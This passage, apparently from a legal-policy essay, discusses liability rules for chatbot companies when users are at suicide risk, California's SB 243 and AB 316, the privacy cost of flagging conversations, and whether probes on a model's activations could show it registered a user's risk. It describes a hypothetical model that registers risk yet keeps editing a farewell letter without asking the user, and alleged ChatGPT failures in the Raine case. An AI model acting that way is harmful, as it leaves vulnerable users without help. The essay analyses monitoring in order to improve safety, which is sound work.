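The strength of the incentive depends on the rule. Suppose that, without a monitor, 100 users are seriously harmed in a year and damages are $10 million for each. A monitor costs $50 million and prevents 60 of these cases. In 20 of the other 40, it flags the user but the company fails to act. The table shows costs in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Company doesn't look | Company looks |
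|---|---|---|
| Liable only for ignoring flags it had | 0 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| Also liable for harm that a reasonable monitor would have prevented | 600 | 50 + 200 = 250 |

If liability requires actual knowledge, the company saves $250 million by not looking at the readings, and 60 more people come to harm. If liability also covers culpable ignorance, looking is much cheaper than not looking. So the worry is a good argument against requiring actual knowledge, but a weak one against liability in general.

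The second rule requires courts to decide what a reasonable monitor would have caught. If they often got this wrong, or expected too much from a company that had tried, the incentive could come back. Lawmakers could also protect some records. California already shields the records of hospital peer-review committees from discovery, so that doctors can examine mistakes candidly. A similar shield for all monitor readings would hide the evidence that families like the Raines most need. It would make more sense to protect experiments on test conversations and leave readings from real ones open to discovery.

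#### The privacy cost

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, and monitoring everyone to find the few in danger exposes everyone else's private conversations too. With the hypothetical probe described earlier, a service with 700 million weekly users would get about 945,000 correct flags and 7 million false ones a week. If people reviewed every flagged conversation, most would belong to users who weren't planning suicide.

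Users already object to much less. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. The same summary quotes OpenAI's admission that sometimes its "classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", so users give up some privacy to monitoring without always getting the protection.

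A company can reduce the loss of privacy by responding to readings automatically, so that nobody reads the user's messages. A high reading could prompt the chatbot to ask Owen whether he was thinking about suicide, and the company could delete the reading an hour later. His sister would then have no record of it to use in court, though an expert could recompute it if the company had kept the conversation and the model.

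A company also can't cite user privacy as a reason for not studying how its model behaves in general, because researchers can run a probe on invented conversations. They can learn whether the model represents suicidal risk, whether it does so while editing a letter, and how often it then fails to ask the user about it.

### What California's laws require

Knowing about a danger doesn't always create a legal duty to act on it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. Some of the pastors knew about an earlier attempt, and he had told them in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. California's Supreme Court still held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. If that reasoning applied to chatbots, a company could know everything about Owen's situation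 and still have no legal duty to help him.

California has since given some chatbot companies such a duty. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT helps with letters, but it also does a great deal else, so it probably isn't exempt. As passed in 2025, the law requires the following of operators:

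- They must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and publish its details.
- The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many such referrals they made and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. They must use evidence-based methods to measure it.

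People whom a violation injures can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The duty to refer depends on what the user expresses, not on what the model represents. Owen never said he wanted to die, so an operator could argue that the duty never arose, even if the model's activations had clearly distinguished him from someone who was merely sad. The annual reports won't reveal this problem, because they count only the referrals a company made. The requirement for evidence-based measurement might eventually lead to the use of probes, but someone would first have to validate them against clinical judgements.

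Another part of the law does depend on knowledge. Operators owe extra protections, such as reminders every three hours to take a break, to users they know are minors. This knowledge requirement gives operators some reason not to find out a user's age. It also raises a simpler version of the unread flag problem. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If no employee ever saw this, it isn't obvious that OpenAI knew it. But the law would protect almost no children if it covered only those whose ages a human had read.

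Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on the same day, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were partly at fault. The law therefore leaves open OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, and it would let Owen's company argue that it couldn't have foreseen his death. Both laws came into force after Adam died, and whether either could affect his parents' case is a separate legal question.

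### If only the developer is to blame

AB 316 reflects a view that many people hold for moral as well as legal reasons. Companies choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A model can't pay compensation, and it is unclear what punishing one would achieve. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against making machines legal persons, partly because people could use them to avoid their own liability. Calling Owen's chatbot complicit might similarly give the company something else to blame. If so, it might seem pointless to ask what the model registered, since a car maker is responsible for faulty brakes even though brakes can't know anything.

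This seems right about who should pay. But the model's internal state is still relevant, because what a company should have known depends on what it could have found out, including by examining the model. Similarly, engineers investigating a crash check whether a warning sensor had detected a brake fault, without assuming that the brakes knew anything.

Suppose 10,000 users are at risk, and the company's existing classifier catches 6,000 of them. A probe on the chat model would catch 7,000. Whether the company was unreasonable not to run the probe depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the probe catches everyone the classifier does, it adds 1,000 people. If the two make independent mistakes, the probe catches 70% of the 4,000 users the classifier misses, which adds 2,800. Among users as indirect as Owen, it might add nobody, if the model represents them only as sad. A court can't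 tell from company emails which of these is true.

The answer also changes what the company did wrong. If the model represented Owen's risk and carried on with the letter, the company failed to connect information it already had with the replies it was selling. A probe or better training might have fixed that. If the model represented only sadness, a probe for risk would have found nothing, and the company failed earlier, when it released a chatbot that couldn't recognize indirect signs of suicidal risk even though its users were likely to show them.

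The company may be liable in both cases, but the evidence that it should have known would differ. In the first case, his sister's lawyers would want the model's weights and an expert who can read its activations. In the second, they would find it more useful to have the company's pre-release test results and the names of the people who had seen them.
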